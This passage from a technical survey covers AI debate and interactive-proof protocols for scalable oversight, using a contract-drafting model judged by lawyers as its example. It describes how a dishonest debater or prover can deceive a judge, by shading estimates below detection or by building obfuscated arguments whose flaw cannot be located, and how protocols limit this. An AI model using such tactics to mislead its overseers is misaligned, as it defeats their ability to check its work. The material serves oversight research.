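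Their basic protocol applies directly to the contract. The procedure M asks the judgment oracle O, which stands in for the lawyer, 2,001,000 questions about single passages and pairs of passages, and accepts the draft if every answer is favorable. For now, we assume that O always gives the same answer to the same question.

1. The drafting model writes out a complete record of M at work, with its prediction of the lawyer's answer to every question and the conclusion that M draws after each answer.
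2. The critic model points to one entry that it considers wrong.
3. The judge looks up that entry and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking the lawyer at most one question. If the entry is right, the drafting model wins. If it is wrong, the critic wins.

Suppose clause 380 contradicts clause 12. A correct record of what M does would end in rejection, so a record that ends in acceptance must contain a wrong entry. The drafting model may have written that the lawyer would see no conflict between the two clauses. The critic then points to that entry, the lawyer reads the clauses, and the drafting model loses. Or the drafting model may have admitted the conflict but accepted the draft anyway, in which case the critic points to the step where the conclusion doesn't follow.

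If the draft is good by M's standard, an honest drafting model writes a correct record, and any entry the critic picks will pass. This proves completeness and soundness with no chance of error. The lawyer's work falls from about 33,000 hours to about a minute.

If M takes T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more than running M once. The judge's time grows with the length of a single question and with log T, and the number of questions to the lawyer stays constant. The critic is essential to this, because a lawyer who instead checked 100 questions chosen at random would have about one chance in 20,000 of finding the single conflicting pair.

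Another version of the debate applies when the firm wants a contract written and not just checked. The drafting model first produces a draft, along with any notes that help to justify it, and the debate then proceeds as before. In the theorem for this version, the honest debater receives a good draft as part of its input, and its time limit covers arguing for the draft but not finding one. So the theorem shows that a good draft can survive scrutiny, but not that the firm's model can write one.

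### Judges who don't always give the same answer

Two lawyers may disagree about whether a passage says what the client wants, and one lawyer may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem therefore lets O answer at random. Each question has its own probability of a "yes", and each answer is independent of the others. M's verdict therefore also depends on chance, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues require it to be right with probability greater than 2/3.

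This creates a new way to cheat. Suppose three lawyers in four would approve a certain passage. Both "yes" and "no" are then possible answers, so the critic can't call either one wrong. A dishonest drafting model could write "yes" at 100 such passages in a row. Each entry would look plausible on its own, but the chance of 100 real approvals is about 3 in 10 trillion. Irving and colleagues had found the same problem in debates about simulations with random noise and left it unsolved.

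The solution is to make the drafting model commit to probabilities and to take the choice of answers out of its hands. At each step:

1. The drafting model states its estimate p̂ of the probability that the lawyer would say yes.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the record shows a yes. Otherwise it shows a no.
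4. The critic either lets the step stand or stops the debate.

For example, if p̂ is 0.75 and the debaters pick 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33, the result is 0.33 and the record shows a yes. As long as one debater picks its number uniformly at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other does. An honest critic can therefore stop a dishonest drafting model from controlling the result.

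For this to work, neither debater may see the other's number before picking its own. The protocol achieves this through cross-examination, which lets a debater or the judge question separate copies of a debater that don't communicate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced the technique in *Writeup* in 2020. It is easy to do with language models, since a developer can query the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

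If the critic never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final entry without asking anyone. If the critic stops it at some step, the judge asks many people only that step's question and compares p̂ with the share who say yes. The drafting model wins if the two are close and loses otherwise.

### Small errors that add up

No sample of people can reveal a tiny error in p̂. A dishonest drafting model could shade every estimate by less than the judge can detect, and over millions of steps the shading might reverse the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on M. They call M K-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle O′,

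|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question),

whatever the input. In words, if the probability of every answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of M's verdict shifts by less than K points.

In the proof, the judge and the critic set their tolerances so that, with high probability, the estimates that survive are within 1/d of the truth, where d is 150K rounded up. A debate that runs to the end is then equivalent to a real run of M with a slightly different lawyer, O′. By the Lipschitz condition, the change of lawyer shifts the verdict by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. After adding the chances that a sample misleads the critic or the judge, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that a false claim wins at most two times in five and a true claim at least three times in five. The margin is thin, but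 the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates would be right 99 percent of the time. They also checked a version of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

When the critic stops a debate, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to K², because telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/K takes about K² samples. This number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, so the protocol saves human effort when K is much smaller than √T, at least for long enough computations.

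### The contract with fallible lawyers

The contract procedure M fails this condition badly because it accepts only if all 2,001,000 answers are favorable. If lawyers raise a false alarm on one question in a million, a flawless draft passes only about 14 percent of the time. K is about two million, as large as the number of questions, so the theorem offers no saving.

The firm could repair M by having it ask 101 lawyers each question and take the majority answer. The drafting model predicts the lawyers' answers, so the firm doesn't have to hire them. If at least nine in ten lawyers would answer each question correctly, a flawless draft almost always passes, and K falls to a little over 5. A question that splits the profession evenly would still make the verdict random, and debate can't fix that.

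With K that small the theorem applies, but its constants are enormous. Under the protocol's formula, the judge must collect 192·d²·ln 100 answers to the disputed question, or about 580 million, which is more than the 202 million that the repaired M would need in total. The constants could probably be much smaller. An error of two percentage points in every estimate would shift the verdict by only about 11 points here, and a few thousand answers are enough to detect an error of that size. Still, "a constant number of human judgments" amounts to one minute of a lawyer's time only if the lawyer always gives the same answer.

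### Why there is no preference dataset

Neither theorem involves preference data or a coverage coefficient, because the judge in a debate looks at the new response itself. The lawyer can answer a question about two clauses in this draft even if nobody has ever compared a draft like it. The theorems therefore hold for every input and against every opponent, with no assumption about how earlier drafts were distributed.

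Debate still depends on data because the debaters need to know how humans judge. Both debaters can query O freely, and only the judge's queries count toward the human input required. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this free access as knowledge of human judgment that a model picks up in pretraining and during practice debates. A real model learns this from examples, so it may predict lawyers poorly on unusual clauses for the same reasons that a reward model does. An honest drafting model could then lose because it misjudged what the lawyer would say, or an honest critic could miss an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with only approximate knowledge of O as an open problem. Lechner and colleagues go further and argue that the theory should center on learning, since earlier work mostly analyzes debate with a judge whom the debaters already know.

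A wrong prediction in a debate is easier to correct than a wrong reward, though. If the critic predicts the lawyer's answer on the disputed point better than the drafting model does, it can have a real lawyer answer the question. A reward model's mistake about a new draft goes undetected until someone collects more data.

### The need for a complete record

Efficient debate works only if there is a complete argument that a person could check step by step, and the debaters have to write out all of it. A computer could write two million entries about a contract. But the 2018 theorem also covers arguments of exponential length, of which the debaters state only a few midpoints, and the efficient version does not cover these. Li and colleagues therefore describe the protocol as correct for "certain limited classes of problems".

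*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the doubly-efficient model and its extensions, responds to the objection that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable form. It argues that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so by the same hypothesis that Lechner and colleagues use, one should be able to imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can be impractical. If a million steps of AI reasoning became a million cubed human steps, the record would have 10¹⁸ entries.

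Such cases could be common, because much of what a model knows comes from its training data. A drafting model might recognize a risky indemnity clause from patterns in millions of contracts. An argument that a lawyer could check might have to go through those contracts one by one, which would make the record about as long as the training data.

The drafting model could argue in its own terms and spell out only the step that the critic disputes, but the critic would have to know which step is wrong before it is spelled out. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 human-checkable ones, this remedy would have the drafting model write 2,000 steps instead of a million. *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters, which found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

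## Debates that break a claim into parts, and flaws nobody can locate

The debate about primes was recursive because Alice kept splitting her claim until the judge could check the piece that was left. Splitting a claim this way means the debaters don't have to write out the whole argument, but the opponent has to know which piece to attack.

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and several colleagues tried recursive debate with people. *Debate update* describes how their debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they read attentively but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. The team found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, they added cross-examination, which stopped debaters from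 making a vague statement early on and deciding later what it meant.

The team found no rule that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but neither knows which step. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying.

### How to hide a false step

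*Debate update* gives a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a contract caps the client's liability. She picks a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, perhaps that a court would apply English law to clause 12. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, the contract caps the client's liability.

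Together these prove her conclusion. Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. When Bob attacks one, Alice splits it again with a new uncertain statement. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. Bob may have an excellent argument that the contract has no cap, but he can honestly say only that any given claim of Alice's has a 99.9 percent chance of being true.

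The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose an honest debater gives an argument with 1,024 necessary steps, all correct, and a dishonest opponent replies that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong, whether the argument is sound or flawed. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when the team had expanded less than half of each argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

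This evidence comes from a small group working on one kind of problem, and Barnes and her colleagues did not systematically test whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes. Still, the debaters found the strategy without training for it, and the team expected it to limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

### A composite number with no factors

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Let N be the product of two secret primes, each about 308 digits long, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. In a version of the example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, she divides the numbers from 2 to √N into, say, ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the intervals. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N is composite without revealing its factors, but he can't tell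 which interval contains the prime. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right each round, and narrowing the range to a single number takes about 308 rounds.

This example works only if factoring is hard, and AI made considerable progress on factoring in 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude in September to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 bits. In November Google's AI agents made 1024-bit keys cheaper to attack, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits (the size of N here) and above remained secure. Google's Cogentic system also proved a new bound on factoring time, which *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) describes as subexponential. A bound of that type still grows faster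 than any polynomial in the number of digits.

There were rumors of a polynomial-time factoring method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. Five days later, in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) still had only rumors of imminent danger to current encryption. So no one has publicly shown that Bob could factor N on an ordinary computer. If someone finds a fast method, Alice could use any other problem where it is easy to learn that a flaw exists but hard to find it.

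Barnes's team considered their factoring example simplistic. An honest debater could point out that finding the flaw requires factoring a huge number, so Bob's failure to find it is no evidence that Alice is right. The physics arguments had no such obvious sign that the flaw would be hard to find.

### Estimates instead of accusations

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

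1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks every subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns the marks into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
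5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ every round, where ρ measures the stability of Alice's argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being marked wrongly, the verdict has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

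Suppose a contract caps the client's liability, and Alice has three good reasons, any two of which would be enough. The verdict is wrong only if Bob marks at least two of them false. If he marks each reason wrongly with probability ε, he makes 3ε errors on average, and each wrong verdict requires at least two errors. So the verdict is wrong with probability at most 1.5ε, and ρ is 1.5. With one round of splitting, the stakes are 1 for the opening answer, 1.5 for the split and 2.25 for the judge's decision.

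If Bob is honest, he gives Alice's answer a probability of 100 percent, and she earns 1 in total. Suppose he instead says 20 percent, so she earns only 0.2 and calls his estimate too low. Bob then has two main options. He can tell the truth about the three reasons, but the verdict is then yes, 80 percentage points above his first estimate, and Alice earns 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Or he can stay consistent with his estimate by marking a random pair of reasons false 80 percent of the time. He loses nothing in this round, but he has given each true reason only a 47 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one, the judge confirms it, and she earns 2.25 × 0.53, again 1.2.

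Alice ends up with 1.4 either way, so Bob would have done better to be honest. If the stakes had stayed at 1, Bob would have gained by lying consistently, because Alice would have ended up with only about 0.73.

### Why hiding the flaw doesn't pay

When Alice is the one lying, Bob can win without finding her mistake. In the factoring example, he says that N is certainly composite and gives each of the ten intervals a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice can gain only by finding an interval where 10 percent is wrong in a direction she can predict. She can't, because she hid the factor so well that she can't locate it either. Suppose the judge now settled one interval. If Alice had said 10 percent was too high, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying it was too low also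 averages zero.

The general proof uses outcome indistinguishability, an idea that Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from work by Cynthia Dwork and others in 2021. Let f be any test that Alice could carry out with a few runs of her own model, with results between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such f,

|average of f with the true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

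Alice's reward in each round is a test of this kind, so if Bob's probabilities pass every test, her average reward in a round is at most about 2δ, however she splits the claim.

To show that such probabilities exist, the proof starts with a Bob who gives all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. Whenever some test can tell his probabilities apart from the truth, the proof shifts them slightly in the direction that the test indicates. This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits it to about 9·2^q/δ² corrections, which is at most 7,200 for three subclaims and δ = 0.1. Bob's strategy is the finished list of corrections, each of which uses Alice's own model.

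Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because measuring how well a test works requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and isn't too large, but we would still have to find him through training. Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the setting assumes two similar models. If Alice were a much stronger model, she might be able to steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

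### The theorem and its price

For a debate with d rounds of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues scale the rewards so that the judge's decision is worth 1 and the opening answer 1/ρ^(d+1). They prove two bounds on V, Alice's expected payoff:

- Completeness. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument on at least a share 1 − γ of inputs, and her argument is ρ-stable at every step on at least the same share. She then has an honest strategy with V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of inputs, whatever Bob does.
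- Soundness. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps the average of V down to at most P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The number of steps he needs is at most a constant times q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the input and each step may run Alice's model.

If the opening reward is 1, an honest Alice who knows her subject earns about 1 per question, while an Alice who is right 70 percent of the time earns barely more than 0.7. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, because a fragile argument doesn't help Alice when she is wrong, though she may lose if it is all she has when she is right.

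The equilibrium result follows from comparing the two bounds. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of inputs drawn from μ, the distribution of questions. Of the 5ε, 2ε allows for inputs where her argument fails the conditions, ε for Bob's imperfect estimates, and 2ε for the players' strategies being only approximately best. With ε = 0.01, she is right more than 95 percent of the time, but the result doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular question.

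This figure assumes that Alice's knowledge and the stability of her argument each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of inputs. With ρ = 1.5, ten rounds (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, that is a strict limit of about one input in 8,650.

Bob's work also grows exponentially in q, because he has to handle every combination of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Even with three parts, Bob's bound is about 10¹³·n steps for the values above, ignoring the constant. The full argument has only 59,049 leaves, the small claims at the bottom of the tree, so writing it all out, as doubly-efficient debate requires, would take far less computation. Bob's bound is lower than the work of writing out the full argument only if the argument is much deeper and ρ² is less than q. A trained estimator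 might need much less computation than this worst-case construction.

### The error in the first preprint

The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in the July 2026 version that three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The original definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits errors in marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true considered by itself.

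The difference is large when every part of an argument has to be true. Suppose a claim has 100 necessary parts, all of them true, and Bob says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His marginal error on any part is only 1 percent, but by his estimates the whole claim is certainly false. His conditional errors are much larger, since he is certain that the last part is false given that the first 99 are true. But Alice can continue with only one part, and Bob's marginal error on that part is just 1 percent. The corrected definition gives this argument a ρ of 100, so it counts as very unstable.

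The correction narrows the set of arguments the theorem covers. The 2025 summary's claims about stability rely on the old definition, so they warrant caution.

### Counting how many parts have to be wrong

The corrected definition turned out to match a quantity that complexity theorists already knew, called fractional block sensitivity. Take the answers Alice gives to her subclaims and the rule that combines them. A sensitive block is a set B of subclaims for which reversing all of her answers in B would reverse the verdict. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

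ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 studies of a drug show that it works, and cites 66 that do. A majority is 50, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 meets the condition at the lowest total, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4. If she cites only 50 studies, one mistake would overturn the claim, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If the claim required all 99 studies to be right, ρ would be 99.

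The weights also show where to look for mistakes. If Alice's claim based on 66 studies is false, at least 17 of those studies don't support the drug. Anyone who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of hitting such a study, even without knowing which ones they are.

### A protocol for every question

In October 2026, Li and colleagues built a simpler protocol on this observation. Bob gives no probabilities, and the parties agree on a limit for ρ in advance.

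1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. By the agreed rule, her answers must support the claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is over the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with chances proportional to the weights tᵢ, and they repeat the process on it.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the claim that is left. Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

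If Alice's original claim is false, Bob catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever her strategy. The subclaims she answers wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the verdict. The block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. She then has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies in each later round.

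Suppose each of the 99 studies depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 observations. Alice claims about two-thirds support every time. At ρ = 4 and depth 3, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Since (63/64)^293 is just under 0.01, 293 runs catch it at least 99 percent of the time. Checking the whole argument would require judging 99³ = 970,299 observations. If Alice's margins were all 50 to 49 and the rules allowed such narrow margins, ρ would be 50 and the same confidence would take about 576,000 runs.

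Depth matters as much as stability. At ρ = 4 and depth 10, reaching 99 percent would take about 4.8 million runs. That is a tiny fraction of the 99¹⁰ leaves but still a great deal of work for human judges.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover–estimator debate in several ways. It holds in the worst case, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every run. Bob doesn't need to know what she knows, so the theorem still holds if she is much more capable than he is. It also avoids the factor of 2^(3q), but Bob has to be able to find the weights. That's easy for a majority vote but may be hard for a complicated rule, which could have an enormous number of sensitive blocks.

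The theorem assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge instead made random mistakes on 1 percent of the final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95 percent of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she lied. The judge could compare loss rates instead, since an honest Alice would lose 1 percent of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5 percent. But telling these rates apart with 99 percent reliability takes about 1,500 runs.

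### No protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Take an argument with d levels in which ρ is at least some fixed value at every split and every leaf asks a different question. Let Bob and the judge work together, see the whole argument, and ask m questions of human judgment, which they can use only as a black box. For any method they choose, there is another possible set of human answers that makes the claim false but changes their chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, they need

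m ≥ (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99 percent reliability, this comes to at least 63 questions, while the protocol uses 293. As the argument gets deeper, the two numbers grow at the same rate.

The proof works because a high ρ leaves many ways to overturn the claim, and no single question bears on many of them. A checker who asks few questions will probably miss some, so an adversary can change the answers where the checker rarely looks.

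This bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. It therefore doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks about one disputed entry but the critic has already compared the entire record with human judgment.

### Whether this solves the problem

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 summary, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. She thought the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it will then reject many honest ones too.

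Barnes compared the factoring argument with an honest proof that a primality test works. Either can be long, and one false step can invalidate it. But debaters who understand the mathematics could quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the proof was wrong, whereas they don't know which interval contains the factor. She wanted a protocol that could tell the two cases apart. Prover–estimator debate can't, and it accepts neither argument unless someone finds a more stable version.

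Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their minds more than Barnes suggested. Many of them had presumably worried that dishonest debaters would win, and the new protocol addresses that worry. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and called for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

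The exchange predates the October 2026 protocol, but Barnes's objection also applies to it. The protocol covers the same class of stable arguments, and the lower bound rules out an efficient way to check unstable ones as long as human judgment is a black box.

How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, since people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and fails if one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims are either precise, such as mathematical ones, or supported by a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could support the precise claims with computer-checked proofs and use prover–estimator debate for the others. Barnes doubted that everything a model knows would fit, and mentioned translation learned without paired texts as a likely counterexample. Such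 a translator, like the drafting model that spots a risky clause, relies on patterns in its training data.

The legal contract is another difficult case. A single unfavorable answer is enough for a draft to fail, so ρ equals the number of questions, and a question picked at random has about a one in two million chance of revealing a single conflict between clauses. Taking a majority of 101 lawyers on each question doesn't help, because there is still only one bad pair to find. The argument for the contract is fragile because the contract itself is, and the drafting model can't fix that by arguing better.

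Li and colleagues suggest two possible ways past the limit. The first is to design a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which theirs does not. The second is to drop the assumption that human judgment is a black box. Classical interactive proofs become much more powerful when the verifier can look inside the computation, but doing the same with a person would mean reading something like the code that produces their judgments. They find this implausible, but leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would be enough.

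## A single untrusted prover questioned by a human judge

The debate protocols need two models, and their guarantees assume that one model argues well for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, because the two models would need equal abilities and the right incentives, and honesty would have to be the easier strategy. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any model. Both groups study what a judge can learn from one prover that may lie about anything.

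### How one prover can match two debaters

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover and uses random numbers to choose the questions. The best-known theorem about such proofs, IP = PSPACE, published by Shamir in 1992, shows that one prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, and that a lying prover almost never succeeds. Debate also settles exactly the problems in PSPACE, so adding a second debater doesn't expand the set of problems that can be settled.

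The proof converts a logical formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula whenever the variables are 0 or 1. It also has values at other points, such as x = 5, where the formula is undefined, and the verifier uses these points to detect false claims.

Suppose the question is how many of the four possible assignments make "x or y" true. The answer is three, but the prover claims four.

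1. The verifier asks for the sum of the polynomial at y = 0 and y = 1, written in terms of x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it has to send something else, say 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's line gives 11 there and the true line gives 6, so the prover now has to defend 11.
3. The prover sends a line in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, say y + 5. The true line for x = 5 is 5 − 4y.
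4. The verifier picks y = 8, where the prover's line gives 13. It then works out x + y − xy for itself, gets −27 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lying prover escapes detection only if the verifier's random number lands on the crossing. Larger formulas produce curves that can cross more often, but the verifier can draw from a huge range. With 100 variables, a degree of at most 10 in each and 10¹⁸ numbers to choose from, a false claim passes with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵. The full proof treats "for every" as a long "and" and "there is" as a long "or", and adds steps to keep the degrees low.

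### A judge who can't be turned into algebra

In the last step, the verifier evaluates the formula at x = 5 and y = 8. If the computation is the contract procedure M, the formula includes the judgment oracle O, and the verifier would have to ask a lawyer about a draft whose words have values like 5 and 8 in place of letters. No such draft exists, and any numbers the lawyer made up would almost certainly not fit a single polynomial. Debate avoids the problem because the debaters choose only true-or-false values, so the judge's final question is always one a person could answer.

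A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Debate = PSPACE relativizes, but Guan and colleagues, citing a 1994 paper by Chang and others, note that IP = PSPACE does not.

Irving argues that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask people questions, but we can't write them down as circuits, so a proof about human judges has to treat them as black boxes. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI will have, and a result that holds for every oracle doesn't require us to know.

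Irving treats this as a rule of thumb for cases where people, or something equally messy, do the judging. Where a program can check the work, the algebraic methods are available again, as they are for self-proving models, which learn to prove their answers to a program. A useful result may also break the rule, which Irving would welcome because methods that don't relativize are often stronger. Relativizing is also not enough by itself, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not of machine intuition.

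### The one answer that nobody checks

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that for any time limit t, there are t-step computations using an oracle that no judge can check with a number of questions that grows more slowly than t, even with help from a single prover. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random but fixed. The result holds even if the judge may converse with the prover, may be wrong one time in three, and faces only cheaters with limited computing power.

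The contract with a single conflict between two clauses shows why. The prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would with a flawless draft, and the judge will catch the lie only by asking about that pair of clauses. To catch it two times in three, the judge would have to ask more than 1.3 million of the 2,001,000 questions.

The proof for random oracles uses the same idea. Barbara and colleagues construct a computation whose result depends on a single oracle answer, and pair each oracle with another that differs only in that answer. The cheating prover runs the honest prover's program and reverses that answer whenever the program queries it. This takes no more queries than the honest prover makes, so limiting the cheater's computing power doesn't help.

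In a debate, the critic finds the bad pair and points to it. With only one prover, nobody does that search for the judge, so any efficient protocol must cover a narrower set of computations or oracles.

### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a review approves a drug if more than half of 99 studies support it, but only 33 do. To get a false approval, a prover has to falsify at least 17 answers, so ε is 16/99, or about 0.16. If the judge checks 13 answers at random, the judge misses all the false ones at most about 9 percent of the time. An ε-robust result has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε, so robustness is a special case of the stability that debate requires.

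The judge must choose which answers to check only after the prover has fixed all of them. Otherwise the prover could answer those questions honestly and lie about the rest. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols handles this with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its predicted answer.
2. It sends a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a hash function. Finding a second list with the same fingerprint should take far too long to be feasible.
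3. The verifier's computer and the prover run a protocol that Kilian published in 1992. It shows that the prover knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation accepts when it uses the answers on the list.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint, and a person answers those questions.

Step 3 can use algebra because the lawyer's answers are now a list of ordinary data, and the calculation no longer involves the oracle. If the prover's claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, and a random sample of 2/ε entries has at most a 14 percent chance of containing no errors. With ε = 0.1, the check takes 20 questions, whether the full computation requires a thousand or a billion.

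Chen and colleagues prove four versions, where σ sets the error probability at 2^(−σ):

| Computation | Holds against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, with all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | Proportional to σ/ε |
| ε-robust, with d rounds of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | About σd/ε, apart from logarithmic factors |
| ε-robust, with questions in any order | Polynomial-time provers | Proportional to 1/ε, for an error of at most 1/2 |
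| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial-time provers | 1 |

The first two versions have statistical soundness, meaning no prover can deceive the judge more often than the error bound allows, however much computing power it has. The other two have only computational soundness, so a prover that could break the underlying cryptography could deceive the judge every time. It is uncomfortable to assume that the prover can't do this when it may be better at mathematics than anyone checking it. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct. Chen and colleagues rely on different assumptions, but those could fail too.

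Statistical soundness requires more computation. The verifier uses a kind of proof in which it checks only a few entries of a list and rejects any list that is far from a valid one. The prover reads those entries out, so the verifier needs further proofs that each question on the list is the one the computation would ask. When questions depend on earlier answers, the prover also sends checksums at the start, so that it can't change an early answer later without detection. The verifier's running time grows with ε times the number of questions times the depth of the computation, but the number of questions a person must answer stays small.

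### An oracle that is a polynomial

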